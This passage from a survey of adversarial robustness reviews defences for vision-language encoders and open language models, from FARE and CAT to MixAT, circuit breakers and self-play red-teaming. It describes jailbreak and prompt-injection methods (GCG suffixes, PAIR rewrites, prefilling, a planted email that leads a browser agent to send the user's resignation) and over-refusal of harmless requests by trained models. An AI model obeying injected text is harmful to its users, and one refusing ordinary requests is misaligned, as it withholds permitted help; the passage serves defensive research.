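Training CLIP is expensive, so the first defences fine-tuned the finished encoder, meaning that they trained it a little further. TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, dates from 2022 and uses the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Let φ be the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t_k the text for class k. The score of class k is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

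f_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) ).

For an image with the true label y, the loss is

−log( exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_k) ),

which is small when the right class scores well above the others. TeCoA uses this loss in the same min-max objective as on CIFAR-10 and adjusts only φ, leaving the text encoder fixed. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, explains why the loss includes the class texts at all: standard adversarial training breaks the match between images and texts, and zero-shot classification depends on that match.

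The original TeCoA used a weak attack with two steps and a budget of 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten steps and a shorter training run, and used those settings when they compared TeCoA with their own method.

They also identified two weaknesses in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the ImageNet class names, so training can distort the embeddings of anything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. If training doubled every number in an image's embedding, the loss would not change, but the language model would receive input very different from what it was trained on.

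### FARE: staying close to the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and trains the new encoder φ with the loss

L(φ, x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖²,

where z is any image within ε of x. The attack looks for the altered image whose new embedding is furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and training pulls the two together. The second term of TRADES works in a similar way, but its reference point is the network's own current output instead of a frozen copy's.

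The clean image x is itself one of the permitted images z. A small loss therefore means that the new encoder gives nearly the old embedding both for attacked images and for clean ones. LLaVA's projection layer and language model learned to work with the old embeddings, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining either of them. Zero-shot classification also survives, because Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity with any text changes by at most

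(2 / ‖φ_Org(x)‖) · ‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖.

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away from it, the similarity to any other embedding can change by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

The loss never reaches zero in practice, so the swap reduces accuracy somewhat. The table gives the 2024 results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, a captioning dataset, and VQAv2, a set of questions about images, and CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets. The number after each method's name is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255.

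| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. At the same training budget, the two are about equally robust on VQAv2 and in zero-shot classification, but FARE-4 loses much less clean performance. On ImageNet, whose labels only TeCoA uses, TeCoA-4 is better on both clean images (75.2% against 70.4%) and attacked ones (44.3% against 33.3%).

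Both methods did far better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output each of six chosen sentences on 25 images. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded even at 2/255. With TeCoA-4 or FARE-4, none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255. This test is easier for the defender because any output other than the exact sentence counts as a failed attack, even if it describes the image wrongly.

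Encoders that fit into an existing model have improved only slightly since. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second term to a FARE-style loss. This term pulls each attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. With both methods trained on the same data, average question-answering accuracy at 4/255 rose from FARE's 23.6% to 24.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) still used TeCoA and FARE among its baselines.

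### Adversarial training from the start

Much larger gains came from replacing the quick repair with adversarial training throughout pretraining, the long first phase in which a CLIP model learns to match images with captions. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) altered each training image so that the model would match it with the wrong captions, and trained the image encoder to match it correctly anyway. To save computation, they used 112-pixel images and a two-step attack for about 5 billion samples, then full-size images and a four-step attack for the last 128 million.

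They then added a second defence during instruction tuning, when LLaVA learns to answer questions about images. They altered images to make the language model predict the wrong next token, and trained it to predict the correct one despite the changes.

With the new encoder alone, LLaVA scored 120.1 on clean COCO images, close to the 121.7 it scored with the original CLIP. Under attacks of size 4/255, it scored 100.1, compared with 52.8 using FARE-4 in the same test. The second defence, trained at 8/255, mainly helped against larger perturbations. It raised VQAv2 accuracy under 8/255 attacks from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5% and the clean COCO score to 108.6.

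The encoder also did well at zero-shot classification, with a few exceptions. Its accuracy on a dataset of car models was 88.0% at 4/255, compared with 12.7% for FARE-4. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy was only 37.8% on clean images, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP, and it fell to 5.0% under attack. Pretraining took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, which most users of an open encoder could not afford, but they can download the trained encoder.

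The new encoder was larger than the CLIP and FARE encoders and had learned from different data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adversarial pretraining. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison by using an adversarially pretrained encoder the same size as CLIP's. Unlike FARE, this encoder was not a drop-in replacement for CLIP's, so they retrained LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with it. Their strongest attack runs in several stages and tries different correct answers as the one to steer the model away from. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

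| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower scores to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's. That may be part of the reason, but they also tested a smaller encoder without this requirement, adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, and it scored just 7.3 on attacked captions. Training on a very large and varied set of images and texts appears to matter more.

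The 2024 figures also depended heavily on the choice of attack and how long it ran. Their attack left FARE-4 with a caption score of 13.0, while a simpler one at the same budget left it with 39.0. Targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against FARE-4 when Malik and colleagues ran them for 10,000 steps, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues had recorded a success rate of 1.7% with 5,000 steps.

Adversarial instruction tuning works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the score under the strongest attack was zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had seen a similar collapse. This probably happens because the attack destroys the useful information before it reaches the language model, which can then only learn to rely less on the image.

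For the same reason, a robust encoder does not protect a model that also uses a fragile one. Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and the original CLIP. On attacked COCO images, LLaVA scored 93.2 with the robust encoder alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone, and 18.1 with both.

Clean benchmarks don't measure all of the performance lost to adversarial training. The robust encoders handle fog poorly, as the CIFAR-10 classifiers did. Between the lightest and the heaviest artificial fog, LLaVA's COCO score fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 61% with the adversarially pretrained encoder and 84% with FARE-4. Loss of contrast lowered the scores even more, by about 94% with both robust encoders and 31% with CLIP.

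Developers who cannot retrain anything can instead add random noise to each image before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this brought ordinary LLaVA close to the robust models, even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies. But they caution that the gains do not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker.

### What a pixel budget leaves out

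Small changes to an image can also jailbreak a model, making it more likely to comply with a harmful request that accompanies the image. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with 40 harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 when the image was clean, 24 when the attacker could change it by 16/255, and 36 at 64/255. With FARE-4, it complied with 13, 15 and 23. The robust encoder removed most of the attack's effect at 16/255, but it did not make the model refuse more often when the image was clean, because it changes only how the model processes images. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. In a larger test by Malik and colleagues, FARE-4 reduced the number of toxic responses at 16/255 from 573 to 274, but at 128/255 it produced more than the original CLIP, 626 against 541.

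An attacker can also ignore the budget and write on the picture. Black letters on a white background change colour values by up to 255 levels, far more than any of the training budgets allow. CLIP learned to recognise text as well as objects, so a label reading "iPod" on an apple can lead it to classify the apple as an iPod. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) finds that irrelevant text in an image pulls the embedding towards the meaning of the words, and that the problem also affects chat models built on CLIP.

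The two kinds of attack start to merge at larger perturbation budgets. When Wang, Xie and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 16/255 against their most robust models, parts of the target sentence began to appear in the altered images. Writing the words in the picture was apparently the easiest way left to make the model output them. The researchers suggest that training on images with misleading text might help, but they did not try it.

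In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) located attention heads, small components of CLIP's image encoder, that pass on written text, and switched them off. Accuracy on pictures with misleading labels improved by up to 22%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, report gains of up to 46.9% from a related method, with a similar loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Both papers measured this loss on tests of recognising what a picture shows, which hardly require reading. The loss would probably be larger for an assistant that has to read menus, forms and screenshots.

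A vision-language assistant needs an encoder that accurately represents both the written words in an image, including an attacker's instructions, and violent or otherwise harmful pictures. The encoder is working correctly in both cases, so the defence has to come from training the whole model not to obey instructions it finds in images, and from moderation models that judge whether a picture is harmful.

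## Open language models: training against attacks in embedding space

A company that releases a language model's weights cannot make other people run a filter with it, so the model's resistance to jailbreaks has to come from its own training. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests as people usually phrase them. Adversarial training, which uses the same min-max objective as for image classifiers, teaches it to also refuse versions of a request that an attack has found, but it is difficult to find these versions quickly enough.

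### The cost of searching through text

An attacker can change an image in small steps by slightly raising a colour value. A prompt cannot be changed this gradually because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing between one token and the next. The gradient still gives the direction that would help the attack, but there is usually no token in exactly that direction, so the attacker has to try out real ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens.

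Most of this research uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best one. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate that a single GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Adversarial training needs a new attack for every harmful prompt in every batch.

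*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, introduced a method called R2D2 that made this just about affordable. R2D2 keeps the suffixes it has already found and improves them by a few GCG steps at a time, instead of starting each search from scratch. Even so, each attack update took 2,570 passes through the network, and the whole training run took about 166 million passes. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the run cost $192 for 16 hours on eight A100 chips. That is a small sum, but the fine-tuned model had only 7 billion weights, and costs rise roughly in line with model size.

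The R2D2 model resisted GCG completely in later tests on 40 HarmBench requests. It did much worse against attacks unlike those it was trained on. When Dékány and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests using persuasion techniques, 65% succeeded.

The R2D2 model also refused many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and the model answered only 17. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite wording could also get it to answer a harmful request. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests for their commanding style as well as their content.

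Testers had missed this because they ran standard benchmarks without the chat template, the formatting that marks each turn of a conversation, but ran safety tests with it. The model therefore looked both useful and robust, although it was not both under the same setting. With the template on, it refused 308 of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, while Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without adversarial training, refused none.

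### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search through tokens by attacking the embeddings instead. A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, and embeddings, unlike tokens, can change by any amount. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
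2. Convert the request into its embeddings E(x) and add a perturbation δ to them.
3. Calculate the gradient of the probability of ŷ, and change δ to make ŷ more likely. Repeat this ten times, keeping the change to each token's embedding within ε.
4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights to make y more likely and ŷ less likely.
5. Train on ordinary conversations as well, with about seven for every harmful request.

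The last two steps minimise the loss

−log p(y | E(x) + δ) + log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u),

where x_u is an ordinary request and y_u is a good answer to it. The three terms pull the model towards the safe answer, push it away from the harmful one and preserve its usefulness. The attack is a targeted one, aimed at a particular harmful answer.

The second term can fall without limit, since a probability can always get closer to zero. In early experiments it tended to dominate training, and the model stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore largely switch off the first two terms once those terms reach set values. For the 7-billion-weight models, they set ε between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of a token embedding.

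The perturbed embeddings generally do not correspond to any text, so it was unclear whether this training would help against real prompts. For Zephyr 7B, it reduced the success rate of GCG from 75% to 5%, and that of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, from 87.5% to 10%. For Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell about as much, from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

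The improvement came from the perturbations, not just from more practice at refusing. Xhonneux and colleagues showed this with CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations in its training data because its loss discourages the model from drifting far from the original. CAPO reduced GCG's success rate against Gemma 2B by 52.5 percentage points, while the same training without perturbations reduced it by 2.5 points.

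A full CAT run took 234,000 passes, about 700 times fewer than R2D2. Part of the reduction came from attacks that took fewer passes, 20 each, and the rest from smaller batches and fewer training steps. Over-refusal remained a problem. The CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, and the share of the 40 harmless requests that Phi-3 Mini answered fell from 97.5% to 65%.

When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on ε, attacks on the embeddings broke every model they had trained. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can alter its embeddings in this way. CAT can protect such a model against hostile text, for example from users of a service built on it, but not against the person running the model.

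### Perturbing and disrupting the hidden layers

Embeddings are the input to a model's first layer. Each later layer produces activations that tend to represent more abstract features of the text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that attacking these activations would affect more of the computation behind a harmful answer. Like CAT, latent adversarial training searches for perturbations with projected gradient descent, but it adds them at several hidden layers. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the researchers chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit on perturbation size. They perturbed only the activations for the prompt.

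Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with embedding perturbations and tested the method on Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for refusal training alone. In a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, the rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. These success rates may be too high, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the responses their judge counted as successes were mistakes. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

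Dékány and colleagues found the method hard to tune. One version preserved Zephyr's MMLU score, but at least one attack succeeded for 97.5% of requests. Another lowered that rate to 52.5% but reduced MMLU accuracy from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

A developer can also perturb hidden layers without searching for a new attack each time. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) found that different jailbreaks work by suppressing the same direction in the model's activations, called the refusal feature. Training can imitate these attacks by removing that feature and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests anyway.

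Circuit breakers use no attacks in training. The method, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), changes the activations that a model produces while it is writing a harmful answer. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the original. Let r be the new model's activations at a chosen layer and r₀ the original's. For harmful answers, the loss is

max(0, cos(r, r₀)),

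which reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. For harmless text the loss is ‖r − r₀‖², which keeps the activations where they were, much as FARE does for an image encoder. Later layers then no longer receive the information they need to continue the harmful answer.

Circuit breakers rely on the assumption that harmful answers produce similar activations whatever the prompt, so developers would not need to anticipate each one. This assumption is only partly true. In 2026 tests on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded on 56%.

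### MixAT: perturbing rewritten requests

CAT and latent training both search for attacks near the original wording of a harmful request. A thorough rewrite of the request may lie far outside the region that ε covers, so Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, also trains on rewritten requests. For half of the training batches, another language model rewrites the requests using randomly chosen persuasion strategies before the attack perturbs their embeddings. For the other half, the attack perturbs the embeddings of the original requests.

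Dékány and colleagues tested four models on 40 HarmBench requests, using seven attacks, one of which was the plain request. They counted a model as failing on a request if at least one attack succeeded. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

| Model | Training | Requests broken by at least one attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU | Training cost |
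|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% | – |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% | $192 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% | $20 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% | $11 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% | $32 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 59.1% | $22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 100% | 99.2% | 77.7% | – |
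| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% | 76.5% | $57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | 75.6% | $30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Original | 100% | 98.8% | 81.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | 79.7% | $113 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | 80.7% | $53 |

An attacker needs only one method that works, so it matters to count successes across all the attacks. Against the CAT version of Llama 3 8B, three of the seven attacks succeeded for 5% of requests or fewer, but PAIR succeeded for 70%. With only 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between MixAT and CAT is far too large to be due to chance.

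The gain depended on combining the two kinds of attack. When Dékány and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on rewrites and perturbations separately, at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% when they perturbed the rewrites. The figure rose to 52.5% when they generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, because the attacks no longer adapted as the model changed. Adding some GCG suffixes to the training attacks lowered it to 15%, but at least tripled the cost.

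MMLU scores barely changed, yet three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Qwen2.5 14B's score on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in open-ended tasks, also fell from 85.3 to 62.3. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so its scores can easily stay the same when a model becomes less willing to answer.

### Why short suffixes can protect against long ones

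Training on real suffixes takes longer as the suffixes grow. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) took 10.2 hours to train Vicuna 7B with suffixes of 5 tokens, 13.8 hours with 20 and 20.4 hours with 50. An attacker can always use a longer suffix than the developer did, but Fu and colleagues argue that the length needed in training grows only with the square root of the attacker's.

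Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each a list of numbers x with a label y that follows a hidden linear rule. The model must infer the rule to predict the label of one more x. The attacker appends M further examples and shifts the x in each by a limited amount. These altered examples stand in for an adversarial suffix.

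The square root comes from two effects. First, the error that the attack can cause grows with (M_test/N)², where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix, and with the square of the model's weights. Second, training against suffixes of length M_train shrinks those weights roughly in proportion to (N/M_train)². Squaring the second expression and multiplying it by the first gives

N² · M_test² / M_train⁴.

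If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, M_test² grows sixteenfold. Doubling the length of the training suffix also makes M_train⁴ grow sixteenfold, so the term stays the same. This result concerns growth rates and does not imply that training on 11 tokens is enough to stop a 120-token attack.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues on five chat models supported the pattern for GCG. They trained the models on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120. For every model, the correlation between the attack success rate and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30%, even for the longest attack suffixes.

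For other suffix attacks, the correlation held only for some models. In a few cases it failed because training had already brought the success rate close to zero. Training on longer suffixes gave no added protection against PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

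### Why embedding perturbations help against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended the same simplified model to explain why CAT works at all. They added an embedding matrix, which converts each input x before the attention layer processes it. Training perturbs the converted inputs by up to ε, while the attacker at test time can change only the original inputs, by up to ρ. They proved that the error under attack is at most on the order of

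(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Since ε appears only in the denominator, training with larger perturbations to the embeddings lowers the limit on the damage from attacks on the inputs.

Their formula for the trained model's prediction also shows that, as ε grows without limit, the prediction shrinks to zero whatever the prompt contains, making the model as useless as one that refuses everything.

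The bound is smaller when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. CAT alone reduced this win rate from 76.9% to 36.7% for Vicuna 7B and from 91.0% to 15.8% for Mistral 7B. Adding the penalty raised the rates to 65.1% and 29.1%, and in most cases attacks succeeded only slightly more often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

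These results are weak evidence for the theory about singular values. Fu and Wang also gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in ordinary CAT. This difference could explain why some models stayed more useful. When they varied the strength of the penalty, neither robustness nor usefulness changed in a consistent direction.

### Rewordings that training did not cover

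Adversarially trained models still fail on some simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it into a less common language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain this by separating two sources of error. The first is failing to find the worst perturbation around each training prompt, a problem CAT handles well. The second is that a few hundred or thousand training prompts represent only a small part of the ways people could ask for something harmful, and a stronger attack around the same prompts doesn't reduce this error.

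Hu and colleagues therefore generate more varied prompts with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so they give it a harmful answer and have it fill in requests that could have produced it. They generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training, and applied CAT to those. They call the whole method distributional adversarial training (DAT).

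A theorem shows why a better generator should help. If the loss on any prompt is at most B, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most τ in total variation distance, then the average loss on the generated prompts is within 2Bτ of the average on real ones. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem cannot be used to certify a model, because nobody can measure τ for all the harmful requests people might write.

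The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark. The inpainting attack also uses a diffusion model to fill in prompts. The last column gives scores for answering harmless requests. These scores are comparable only within this table.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random variations | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
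| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

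When Dékány and colleagues tested this same model, MixAT with GCG, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests. That measure covers only the attacks tested, and the figure here is 77%, almost entirely because of one attack that the earlier test did not include.

The same caution applies to DAT, whose training prompts came from the same generation method as the inpainting attack. That attack is therefore not truly held out, even though the harmful behaviours in the test came from a different benchmark. DAT's advantage over earlier methods comes almost entirely from the inpainting column. On Qwen2.5 14B, the success rate for any attack was 18% against DAT and 75% against MixAT with GCG.

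Both the perturbations and the new prompts made the model more robust. A model trained without perturbations resisted inpainting, but random variations succeeded against it for 88% of behaviours. Raising the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22% when the most effective candidates were used. With the 16 least effective candidates, the success rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt.

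### Reducing over-refusal

Most methods in these comparisons made models refuse harmless requests more often. Circuit breakers seem to be an exception in the last table, but Hu and colleagues point out that the circuit breakers' training data included XSTest itself.

Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness to some extent. Dékány and colleagues train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, and can strengthen or weaken its effect after training by multiplying it by a constant. For MixAT, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Above 1, the model began to refuse far too often. Hu and colleagues instead add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. When they tuned DAT to comply with harmless requests nearly as often as the original model, it was still about as robust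 to inpainting as earlier methods.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-refusal in a separate phase after adversarial training. The first phase removes the refusal feature and trains the model to refuse without it. The second calibrates the model's hidden layers so that it refuses fewer harmless requests, including "pseudo-harmful" ones that only look dangerous.

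*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 conference paper, builds the restriction into training. The method simulates the activations of a jailbroken model, then learns to push them towards refusal while leaving the activations for harmless requests unchanged. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across six families of jailbreak and three models. All six families are well known, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive attacks.

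### Training a model to fail less harmfully

All these methods are designed to make successful attacks rarer, and most tests count every success equally. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also try to make the remaining successes less useful to the attacker. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that looks valuable to an intruder. Their honeypots are answers that stay on the topic of a harmful request and look harmful, but contain nonsensical or impossible steps.

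Training ranks the possible outcomes. A refusal is best, a honeypot is bad and a usable harmful answer is worst. The loss penalises both kinds of harmful answer, then adds a term that compares them:

−log σ( β · [ s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m ] ).

Here s is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, m is a margin and β sets how sharply the loss reacts. The term is small when the honeypot is more likely than the usable answer by more than the margin. Simko and colleagues added this term to circuit breakers and to a simpler defence that makes harmful answers less likely.

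A group of four standard judges flagged honeypots almost as often as genuinely harmful answers, at 90.6% and 93.3%. On a usability scale from 0 to 4, people rated the harmful answers 3.38 on average and the honeypots 1.50. An ordinary attack success rate may therefore count many answers that are of little use to anyone.

Simko and colleagues tested the defences with an attacker model that learns to write better jailbreaks through reinforcement learning. With honeypot training, the attacker's average success rate across the judges fell from 78.6% to 59.9% for the simpler defence on Llama 3 8B, and from 72.8% to 55.1% for circuit breakers on Qwen3 8B, but it rose from 47.4% to 54.6% for circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B. They had chosen the settings using a different attack, and the strong preference for honeypots that worked best against that attack seems to have worked poorly against this one.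 Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

Human ratings confirmed that the successful attacks on Qwen3 8B produced less usable answers. The average rating fell from 2.43 to 1.71 for the simpler defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 for circuit breakers. In one set of tests, a weak preference for honeypots worked better overall than a strong one or none. Harmful answers appeared in 58% of attacks without the preference term, 55% with a weak one and 66% with a strong one, and 58%, 47% and 43% of those answers were usable. Multiplying the two rates gives usable harmful answers in roughly 34%, 25% and 29% of attacks.

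Honeypot training did not consistently help against an attacker who had the model's weights and could optimise the embeddings directly towards a large set of usable harmful answers.

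## GPT-5.6: adversarial training with an automated attacker

OpenAI trains a language model as an attacker to write the kind of readable, persuasive text that an outsider might plant in an email or on a web page. Training against perturbations of a model's embeddings takes little compute, but it does not produce such text. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, its strongest attacker up to then, and reported that it had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of models made up of the flagship Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna.

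The main target was prompt injection, where a refusal is not enough, because the model still has to complete the user's legitimate task.

### The Atlas browser agent

OpenAI had used a similar attacker in December 2025 to harden the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and the rewarded ones become more likely, to train a language model to attack the agent. Before submitting an attack, the attacker could send drafts to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on each draft and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used these to revise the draft. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to users, so its attacker had an advantage over outsiders.

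Some of the attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent further, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It gave no attack success rates for either version. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

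### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

If developers train the attacker first and the defender afterwards, the attacker learns the weaknesses of a model that is about to change. In self-play, attacker and defender learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) tests self-play as a defense against jailbreaks, using a method called Self-RedTeam in which a single model plays both roles.

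As the attacker, the model receives a simple request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it so that it is harder to judge. As the defender, it then answers the rewritten request without seeing the reasoning behind the rewrite. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender earns rewards for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the exact opposite. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything loses many rounds.

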